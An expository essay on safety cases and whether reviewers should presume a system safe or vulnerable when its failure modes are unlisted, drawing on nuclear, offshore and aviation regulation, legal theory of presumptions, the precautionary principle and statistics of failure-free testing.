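# Presumed safe or presumed vulnerable: default assumptions in safety cases when failure modes are unknown

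## Safety cases and the problem of unlisted failures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or other reviewer decides whether the argument holds. The practice comes from British nuclear licensing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal start to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. Chemical works, offshore oil platforms and railways in Britain adopted the practice between 1984 and 1994. Military aircraft, high-rise buildings and driverless cars now have safety cases too, and developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to sketch them.

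Older safety laws often required specific safeguards against accidents that had already happened. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two outlets from every seam. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, compared that rule with the regulations that Britain made in 1984 after chemical disasters at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. (Lord Cullen, a judge, had led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988.) The 1984 regulations required manufacturers using certain dangerous substances to find the major hazards of their own sites and demonstrate that they controlled them, without prescribing particular safeguards. According to Cullen, the approach changed because major accidents often happen when several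 factors coincide, so the next one is unlikely to look exactly like the last.

Safety cases spread partly because lawmakers could not list every danger. A safety case still requires a list of dangers, but the operator writes it instead of lawmakers.

### An argument about a factory press

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, works through an argument about the control system of an industrial press, a machine that closes with enough force to crush a hand. Cut down to two branches, it looks like this:

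- Top claim: the control logic of the press is free of faults.
  - First sub-claim: the logic meets all of its safety requirements. Evidence: test results.
  - Second sub-claim: the logic is free of all identified software hazards, such as the press closing when it should not. Evidence: a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and the results of tests aimed at those hazards.

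Evidence is of little use in a safety case until someone explains why it supports the claim. Kelly had reviewed real safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees and almost nothing on how they bore on safety. The argument also needs a scope, since almost anything is dangerous if used the wrong way (his example is a house brick). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts the objective as a fourth component, alongside argument, evidence and scope. It states outright that the default is to consider the system unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

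Even if an inspector checks every item in the press argument and finds no mistake, the press may injure someone, because the second sub-claim covers only identified hazards. Concluding that the press is safe requires a further premise, that the list of hazards leaves out nothing important. The first sub-claim has a similar gap, since engineers derive many safety requirements from the hazards they know about.

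The yearly probability that a system causes a catastrophe, R, is roughly R_L + R_U, where R_L is the part that comes from listed failures, R_U is the part that comes from unlisted ones, and all three are small. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Even if a developer proves that R_L is 0.4 in ten million, the system meets this limit only when R_U is below 0.6 in ten million, and tests of listed failures don't provide an estimate of R_U.

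Regulators know that a safety case presumes a complete list of hazards and failure modes, and they ask operators to support that premise. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, a safety case should be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", and the operator should identify hazards and failure modes by a thorough and systematic process. Wilkinson, then an Australian offshore safety official, writes in *Safety Cases* (2002) that operators must demonstrate that they have identified all the relevant risks, but he grants that few if any safety cases are complete in practice.

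Wilkinson gives the example of a 1970s oil platform that engineers had modified to take an extra pipeline. While preparing the safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, so any failure there would have had major consequences. The repair cost about £6 million. This systematic search found a serious hazard before it hurt anyone, but competent people had earlier altered the platform without noticing it. A good search is a reason to think that fewer hazards remain, but we cannot infer from it how many are left.

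### Failures by accident and failures on purpose

A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong. In the press, for example, a worn relay might stick or a line of code might misread a sensor. Engineers call the source of harm (here the closing press) a "hazard" and look for the failure modes that could let it cause harm.

The attack surface, by contrast, is all the points at which an adversary can act on the system. It includes a socket through which a technician can reload the press's software, and also the technician, if someone can bribe or fool him. None of these points need be faulty. Safety engineers have often left them to other specialists. Kelly mentions that the scope of a safety case may exclude sabotage, and Feakins and colleagues describe safety cases and security cases as historically separate fields, despite efforts to join them.

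The distinction matters for unlisted failures because a fault's rarity protects against accidents much more than against attacks. Suppose that one combination of inputs in a million makes the press close at the wrong moment, and that the press runs 1,000 cycles a day with inputs that vary at random. The fault will then appear about once in three years, and in a machine that runs less often it may never appear. An adversary with a copy of the controller can try a million combinations in advance, find the bad one, and use it whenever he likes. An unlisted fault can stay harmless for decades by luck, but only if nobody capable goes looking for it. A low accident rate, even a perfectly measured one, is therefore weak evidence of safety from attack.

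### Risk and deep uncertainty

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For familiar equipment, records may supply both. If 1,000 valves ran for ten years and 20 stuck, 0.2 per cent a year is a sensible estimate of the failure rate, and anyone who doubts it can check the records. A nuclear safety case typically includes a fault schedule, a table of starting events that gives the frequency of each, its consequences if nothing stops it, and the measures meant to stop it.

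Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on or list the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or both. Frontier AI is a current example. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and whether particular safety methods work. Feakins and colleagues add that it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should list.

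Disputed probabilities are easier to handle in a safety case than unlisted failures. An engineer who does not know how strong a pressure surge will be can assume a pessimistic figure and build a thicker pipe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for roughly this approach, with appropriate conservatism where knowledge is uncertain but without undue pessimism. When nobody has thought of a failure, the engineer has no figure to adjust, and a thicker pipe does not protect against a danger unrelated to pressure.

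Some protections work without a full list of failure modes. A sprinkler can put out a fire whose cause nobody foresaw. Nuclear designers rely on "defence in depth", several layers of protection that are as independent as practicable, so that a later layer makes up for the failure of an earlier one. Such layers can lower R_U as well as R_L. How far they lower R_U depends on whether the unforeseen event leaves the later layers intact, which is itself an assumption about an unlisted failure.

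### Presumption, burden and standard of proof

A reviewer eventually has to decide on the available evidence, and three rules shape the outcome. A presumption is what the reviewer takes as true when deciding, unless there is enough evidence against it. Under a presumption of safety, the reviewer treats the system as safe unless someone shows a serious flaw, while under a presumption of vulnerability, the reviewer treats it as seriously flawed unless someone shows that it is safe enough. The burden of proof is the duty to provide the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. In court, a prosecutor and a person suing for damages both bear the burden, but the prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing normally has only to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

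People tend to treat the three as one, because a presumption of danger normally comes with a burden on the operator. Cullen's lecture describes two British regimes that put the burden on the same party but had opposite defaults while a safety case was under discussion. The chemical regulations of 1984 and the offshore regulations of 1992 both required the operator to write the case. For chemical sites, the regulator never formally accepted it, though it could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied. A plant could keep running in the meantime unless other powers were used to stop it. Offshore, the activity was unlawful until the regulator had accepted the case, so an oil platform could not start operating before then.

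The burden of proof can also shift partway through a case. Cullen cites a 1967 House of Lords decision, *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons*, on a duty to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The injured worker had to prove that the workplace was not safe, and if he did, the employer had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

What counts as enough evidence differs between driverless cars and British nuclear reactors. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and trials on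 real roads to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. A British nuclear operator also bears the burden of proof, but must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. It has to document every option it considered for reducing risk and justify each rejection, either because the option was less effective or because its cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Even the world's safest reactor could therefore fail if its operator had left out a cheap further safeguard, whereas such an omission would not stop a car from passing the comparison with a human driver.

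Strictly speaking, much of this difference concerns how safe the system must be rather than the standard of proof, which is how sure the regulator must be. To isolate the effect of the standard of proof, suppose two regulators each require proof that a brake fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and each maker runs independent trials without a failure. A brake that did fail once in 1,000 uses would pass *n* trials by luck with probability 0.999ⁿ. The first regulator accepts the claim once that probability falls to one half, which takes about 690 trials. The second requires it to fall to one in a hundred, which takes about 4,600. The second maker therefore needs almost seven times as much testing, even though the claim and the burden of proof are the same.

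On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case written by the original manufacturers in 2004–05 had called the aircraft safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official review, names "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of military safety cases of that time. Their writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have been examining why it might not be. The Nimrod is an imperfect example of an unlisted failure, because fuel and great heat were visibly close together and the manufacturers had left 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, without proper closure or mitigation. But the safety case was meant to prove that the aircraft was safe, and in effect it started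 from that assumption. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename such documents "risk cases" for this reason. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, though a new name would not have added any hazards to the list.

By then, British courts had taken two approaches to dangers that nobody could have listed in advance. A 1937 law required every factory hoist to be "properly maintained", and in 1949 the House of Lords held that the mere failure of a hoist put the employer in breach, even if nobody could have anticipated the failure or explained it afterwards. For the duty to fence dangerous machinery, however, judges read "dangerous" as covering only reasonably foreseeable dangers, so an unforeseeable failure lay outside the duty. Unlike those judges, who ruled after an accident, a safety case reviewer must decide beforehand what to assume about the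 failure modes missing from a list that everyone knows is incomplete, and who must show otherwise.

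## How a presumption settles a decision when evidence runs out

A reviewer with an incomplete list of failure modes still has to approve the system or refuse it. Postponing the choice is also a decision, because the system either runs or stands idle in the meantime. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983) uses a concept from law to examine how people act under this kind of uncertainty. As Matida summarizes the concept in *El derecho como punto de partida del concepto filosófico de presunción*, to presume is to assume an unknown fact from a known one in order to act on it. In English law, for example, if nobody has heard from a man for seven years (the known fact), a court presumes that he is dead (the unknown fact), and his heirs can inherit. The presumption no longer holds if he turns out to be alive.

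Safety reviewers typically know that competent people looked for serious flaws and found none. From that fact, a rule could presume either that the system is safe or that it has a flaw nobody has found. The search results are the same under both rules, so whoever writes the rule needs some other reason to choose between them.

Theories of presumption usually start from Richard Whately's textbook on rhetoric, though it offers little theory of its own. Godden and Walton (2007) explain in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* that, for Whately, a presumed claim need not be probably true; it stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He thought there was a presumption against every change, but he also imagined a reformer replying that every restriction is an evil, so its defenders must prove it necessary. These presumptions conflict over a proposed ban on a new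 machine, because the machine is a change and the ban is a restriction. Whately left it to common sense to decide which presumption is stronger. Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that nobody has the authority to make such rules binding in ordinary argument. A safety regulator does have that authority, but it still has to justify the rule it chooses.

### Grounds for choosing a presumption

Godden and Walton, who draw on Ullmann-Margalit among others, distinguish epistemic, moral and procedural grounds for a presumption. An epistemic ground concerns which answer is more likely. People who vanish for seven years without a word are presumed dead because most of them probably are. A moral ground concerns which mistake is worse. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and that reason would hold even if most defendants were guilty.

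Procedural grounds for a presumption concern how workable the rule is, and in safety reviews they can support either presumption. The manufacturer of a press has the design documents and can run as many tests as it likes, which is a reason to make the manufacturer supply the evidence. But a critic can prove that a flaw exists with one demonstration, while no number of clean tests proves that there are none. Requiring the manufacturer to prove that there are none amounts to a ban, so a workable presumption of vulnerability needs a standard of proof that a safe system can meet.

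A presumption is a standing rule, so its defenders can appeal to its results over many cases. Ullmann-Margalit (2000), in an extract titled *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, considers a presumption in favour of having more knowledge before acting. She writes that defending it means defending the belief that following it leads to better results in the long run than following its opposite. This kind of defence suits factory presses, because a regulator can compare injuries across thousands of machines. If a catastrophe has never happened, the regulator has no cases to compare and has to rely on estimates of how bad each mistake would be.

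### Presuming a flaw without believing in one

A climber who ties on a second rope acts as if the first might break, though she may be almost certain it won't. People also act on presumptions about each other without being sure of them. If a friend doesn't turn up for coffee, *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) suggests that you should probably presume he forgot, not that he meant to humiliate you. You can presume this even if you privately have doubts about him.

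A reviewer can presume that a system has a serious flaw without thinking that it probably has one. This distinction between presuming and believing helps with an old dispute in the philosophy of science, which Steel describes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. According to the argument from inductive risk, how much evidence scientists need before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. The most common objection is that this treats accepting a hypothesis as merely acting on it. A presumption is openly a rule for action, so a reviewer can use one without taking sides in the dispute. She considers how serious a mistake would be when deciding whether to withhold the system, but not when estimating the probability of a flaw.

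People can later mistake a decision based on a presumption for evidence. Suppose an inspector finds no fault in a press and passes it under a presumption of safety. If the next inspector cites that approval as evidence that the press is safe, he is treating the presumption as a test result. A refusal under a presumption of vulnerability can also mislead if people cite it as a finding that the system is dangerous.

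### Raising an issue and proving it

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* contrasts the burden of persuasion, which requires proving a claim to the full criminal or civil standard, with the much lighter burden of production, which requires only enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. Some courts have spoken of a mere "scintilla" of evidence. In England, a defendant who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

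Two regulators can both presume that a press is safe and still treat the same complaint very differently. Suppose a worker reports that the press closed once while its guard was open. One regulator accepts the report as enough to raise the issue, stops the press, and makes the manufacturer show that the fault is absent or harmless. The other, whose rule protects the manufacturer far more, lets the press run until the worker proves the fault, which he may be unable to do without access to the controller.

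Under a presumption of vulnerability, the manufacturer has to persuade the regulator that the press is safe enough. Critics may raise doubts, and the regulator has to decide which ones deserve an answer. Any machine might have a flaw nobody has thought of, so if that possibility alone could defeat a safety case, none could succeed. But a near miss or a gap in the tests gives the manufacturer something to investigate.

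Lawyers also disagree about what is left of a presumption once someone has brought evidence against it. Some hold that the presumption disappears and the court simply weighs the evidence. Others think this makes presumptions too weak and that they should keep some force. Prakken and Sartor, in *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, argue that the disagreement is largely not about logic. If they are right, a regulator can't deduce the answer from the idea of a presumption and has to write it into the rules. But Godden and Walton hold that rebutting a presumption should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite.

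### The probability at which withholding becomes the better choice

The moral ground for a presumption can be turned into a number. Suppose that releasing a system with a serious flaw costs H, that withholding a system without one costs W, and that the correct decision costs nothing either way. H is an average, since a serious flaw may never cause an accident. If p is the probability of a serious flaw, releasing the system has an expected cost of pH and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Withholding is better when

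pH > (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > W/(W + H).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of one half, which matches the civil standard of proof. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as saying that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, about 91 per cent.

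Now let W = 1 and H = 500. The threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent.

| Probability of a serious flaw | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1.00 | Release |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | About equal |
| 1% | 5.00 | 0.99 | Withhold |
| 5% | 25.00 | 0.95 | Withhold |

If experts put the chance of a serious flaw at between 1 and 5 per cent, their fivefold disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because every estimate in that range favours withholding the system. The reviewer therefore doesn't need a presumption. Nor is she acting on a belief that the system is flawed, since even on the most pessimistic estimate it has a 95 per cent chance of being free of serious flaws.

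If the estimates run from 0.01 to 5 per cent, they fall on both sides of the 0.2 per cent threshold. The lowest favours release and the highest favours withholding, so when nobody can narrow the range, the presumption settles the decision. Under a presumption of vulnerability, the developer has to produce evidence that lowers the top of the range below 0.2 per cent. Lowering only the bottom, say from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent, does not help the developer. Under a presumption of safety, whoever objects to release has to produce evidence that raises the bottom of the range above 0.2 per cent.

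It is tempting to avoid the presumption by averaging. Imagine that one expert says 5 per cent and another says 0.01 per cent. If the reviewer gives the pessimist a 4 per cent chance of being right, the average comes to 0.21 per cent and she should withhold the system. If she gives the pessimist 3 per cent, the average is 0.16 per cent and she should release it. This does show how little credence a pessimist needs when H is large. But the verdict now depends on a single percentage point that the reviewer would struggle to defend to anyone who disagreed. (A statistician who expresses a presumption as a prior, the probability assigned before any tests, has the same difficulty.)

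Another approach is deliberate pessimism, which *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls ambiguity aversion. When we cannot assign sharp probabilities, we decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. With a range of 0.01 to 5 per cent, the worst expected loss is 25 for releasing and about 1 for withholding, so the reviewer withholds. This gives a presumption of vulnerability a rationale that depends on the figures for W and H but not on invented weights.

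### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In practice, the reviewer can often wait and learn more before making a final decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this choice in 1974, using the example of wilderness that a developer could not restore after building on it. If people might later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. Economists call this "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

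Waiting can be worthwhile even when the probability of a flaw is below the threshold. With W = 1 and H = 500 as before, and a 0.1 per cent probability of a serious flaw, releasing now has an expected loss of 0.5 and withholding forever has one of about 1, so a reviewer with only those options should release. But she may also be able to wait a year for a new test that never raises a false alarm, with a loss of 0.1 from the delay if the system is safe. The expected loss from waiting is then about 0.1 if the test catches every serious flaw. It rises to about 0.35 if the test catches half of them, because half the original risk remains, and to about 0.55 if it catches a tenth. Waiting is better than releasing now if the test catches more than a fifth of serious flaws.

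Waiting is useful only for what the developer learns in the meantime. A developer that spends a year rerunning its old tests faces the disadvantages of delay and learns almost nothing about unlisted failures. Some of those failures may appear only in use, in which case a small trial that the operator can stop would reveal more than waiting.

Whether an operator can stop depends on how it released the system. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot recall the copies. Being able to withdraw a system lowers H, provided that some sign of trouble appears before the catastrophe.

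Irreversibility does not always favour caution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. The death of a patient waiting for a treatment is as irreversible as the death of a patient killed by it. The cost of complying with a regulation can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions equipment that serves only one purpose. If a regulator orders a factory to buy such equipment and then changes its mind, the factory cannot get its money back, so there is value in waiting before regulating.

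### The precautionary principle

The best-known general presumption of danger comes from environmental policy. The precautionary principle had a forerunner in Germany in the mid-1970s, and Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports that at least 14 international documents contain a version of it. These versions vary widely in strength. According to the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, written by a group that included scientists, officials and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Under still stronger versions, an activity must stop until scientific evidence shows that it will not cause such damage.

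Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, like the Rio Declaration's, which he considers a truism, though a useful one when an industry demands certainty before it will accept any regulation. He attacks a strong version, under which a regulator must act on any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version gives no guidance, because the regulation will often create a plausible risk too, and the principle then forbids the regulation as well. This differs from the usual objection, which is that the strong version would be ruinously expensive.

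Some of these risks come from losing a benefit. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Other risks come from substitutes. A country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. In 2001 American officials were deciding whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five a year to more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies, whose customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. Since either limit might have led to some arsenic poisoning, a regulator who wanted to prevent every plausible case could not have chosen either one.

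Sunstein gives a mostly psychological explanation for why the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, tend to think of nature as benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. When they consider only one of the risks, the cautious choice looks obvious. He offers no replacement principle, but asks regulators to consider the risks on all sides.

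Someone who applies the strong principle only to releasing a system treats W as zero. This makes the threshold zero too, so any chance of a flaw is enough to withhold. Sunstein's examples show that W can be large and can include deaths. If W is 50 instead of 1, with H still at 500, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, and every estimate between 1 and 5 per cent favours release. His objection therefore defeats a presumption of vulnerability that leaves out W, but not one whose defenders can show that they counted W and found it small beside H.

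Defenders of the precautionary principle have tried to restrict it so that it no longer condemns its own recommendations. One proposal is to ignore risks below a fixed level of evidence. Steel points out that the contradiction returns if the harms of a precaution also reach that level, as they may. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that precaution makes sense only relative to a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs help resistant bacteria spread. Steel replies that someone setting a general policy on antibiotics has no good reason to ignore resistance, and I think most readers of Sunstein would agree.

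Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin is extreme. With W = 1 and H = 2 it would withhold a system even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion. Gardiner therefore confines it to a core case, which Steel sums up in four conditions:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
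- The precaution is certain to avoid catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative to the precaution might end in catastrophe.

These conditions remove the contradiction, since a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to work has no serious drawback. Steel objects that they also remove the difficulty, because almost any sensible decision rule would recommend such a precaution. The core case therefore offers little guidance when one of the conditions fails, as it usually does. For instance, withholding one company's AI model is not certain to avoid a catastrophe if a rival releases a similar model.

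Steel's version of the precautionary principle keeps the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction, and so rules out decision procedures that stall whenever the science is unsettled. A particular precautionary rule then specifies how much evidence of harm is needed, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. All three can be adjusted, within two limits. Consistency requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

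The rule "ban anything that might cause serious harm" supports a ban on nuclear power. But the ban might also cause serious harm by increasing coal use, so the rule counts against the ban too and cannot justify it. Another rule might require some scientific evidence of harm, and then a safer substitute where one is feasible. That rule could justify replacing a reactor with a power source for which there is no comparable evidence of harm, but not with a coal plant.

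An official might adjust the rule's conditions until it produces the ban she already wanted. The consistency test makes this harder because she must also apply the adjusted rule to the ban's effects. For example, a regulator that presumes an untested drug is dangerous would have to use the same standard of evidence to consider what happens to patients who go without it.

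## What tests without failures show

A developer whose system is presumed vulnerable normally begins with tests, and the best result it can hope for is a long run without a failure. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests and on what the reviewer assumed before testing began.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails in any one use. As with the brake trials described earlier, a system passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the tests resemble real use. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out solves

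(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

By the "rule of three", a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is still possible after 3,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests are not enough to distinguish these cases. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a three in four chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and would then fail about 10,000 times in 100 million uses.

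Doctors met this problem early, since a new operation may have caused no deaths only because few patients have had it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reading reports of zero complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 5 per cent, but not one of 4 per cent.

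Drug companies use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The study added a control group because about 16 liver problems were expected in a group of that size. The rule works best for failures that have no other common cause.

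### Failure rates too low to test

For civil airliners, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

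Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. For a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, they found that testers would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought that developers of such expensive systems could rarely afford more than ten copies.

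Testers can try to save time by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

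Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 inputs, independently, two would fail together only about three times in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. Programmers make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one version is often hard for the others.

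Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers can reach the aviation target in 16 days if the system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through the reviewer's beliefs. For a reviewer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a program runs for a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

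t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. A reviewer could reach even odds on a million hours after the same test only if she started with a strong belief that the program was reliable. In one example, she must give it a 46 per cent chance of running a million hours without failure before the test begins, and the test raises this only to 50 per cent.

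That confidence might come from the developer's methods. But if a method has succeeded on all eight of its previous projects, and a reviewer knows nothing else about it, the same kind of calculation gives only a 90 per cent chance that it will succeed on the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable systems exist. Some American telephone exchanges had reportedly kept their downtime to three minutes a year. But they argue that nobody could have known the exchanges were this reliable until they had run for a very long time.

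Regulators have responded in two ways. Guidance for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors and relied instead on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. British nuclear guidance made a limited presumption of vulnerability that no amount of testing could rebut. No safety case could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get some of it elsewhere.

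### A presumption as a starting probability

The 5 per cent in the rule of three is the probability that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass every test by luck, not the probability that a system's failure rate exceeds the limit. Calculating the probability of a flaw after the tests requires a prior, meaning a probability assigned before testing, which a presumption can supply.

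Take a flaw that, if present, makes a system fail once in 1,000 uses. A flawed system passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and a sound one always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a flaw after a clean run is

0.37q/(0.37q + 1 − q),

where q is the prior. One reviewer presumes safety and starts at 10 per cent, while another presumes vulnerability and starts at 90 per cent. The table shows where clean runs of different lengths leave them.

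| A flawed system fails | Clean tests | Started at 10% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 1,000 | 4% | 77% |
| Once in 1,000 uses | 5,000 | 0.07% | 6% |
| Once in 1,000 uses | 10,000 | 0.0005% | 0.04% |
| Once in a million uses | 10,000 | 9.9% | 89.9% |

For the more frequent flaw, enough clean tests bring both reviewers' estimates of the probability that the system is flawed close to zero. For the rarer one, 10,000 clean tests barely change either estimate, because a flawed system would have a 99% chance of passing them all.

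With the costs assumed earlier, release is better once the probability of a flaw falls below about 0.2 per cent. The first reviewer reaches that point after about 4,000 tests without a failure, and the second after about 8,400. The sceptical presumption therefore requires about 4,400 more tests, which a software developer may be able to run overnight. If the flaw causes one failure in a million uses, the difference is 4.4 million tests.

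These figures assume that the reviewer knows how often a flawed system fails. She does not know this for an unlisted failure, and the rarer she thinks it might be, the more tests the system must pass before she stops presuming it is flawed. A reviewer who starts out 100 per cent certain that the system is flawed will stay certain however many tests it passes.

### The least favourable prior

Few experts can honestly supply a complete prior. During the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in the early 1990s, experts struggled to agree on even a single number. The reactor's main protection system depended on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware backup, then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would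 be acceptable. The regulators accepted that figure, and extensive tests after licensing supported it.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how people seem to have reasoned at one stage. They were fairly confident that the system was better than one in 10,000, so they felt safe treating the weaker figure of one in 1,000 as true. The paper examines when that step is justified.

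Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the expert only for what he is willing to assert. Suppose he is 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. Many priors fit this statement, and the method picks the one that makes the system look worst. Before any tests, that prior puts the 99 per cent at a failure rate of exactly 0.0005 and the other 1 per cent at certain failure. If x is the expert's doubt and y is the rate he claims, the chance of failure on the next demand is then

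x + y − xy,

which here comes to about 0.0105. That is 21 times the rate he claimed, and almost all of it comes from his 1 per cent doubt. To justify treating one in 1,000 as true on the strength of belief alone, he would need to be 99.91 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

Tests without failures quickly lower the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand. A system that always fails would have failed the first test, so the worst prior can no longer place the doubt there. After 50 clean demands, it places the doubt at a failure rate of about one in 50, which is high enough to matter and low enough for the system to have passed by luck. The chance of failure on the next demand drops to 0.00057, and after 1,000 clean demands to 0.000504. It never drops below 0.0005, however long the run, because the expert asserted nothing about lower rates.

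He can get below this floor by asserting that the system may have no faults. If he gives that a 50 per cent chance, 1,000 demands without a failure bring the figure down to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable making this claim about a very simple, formally checked design than guessing at tiny failure rates. The claim is much harder to make about a large AI model.

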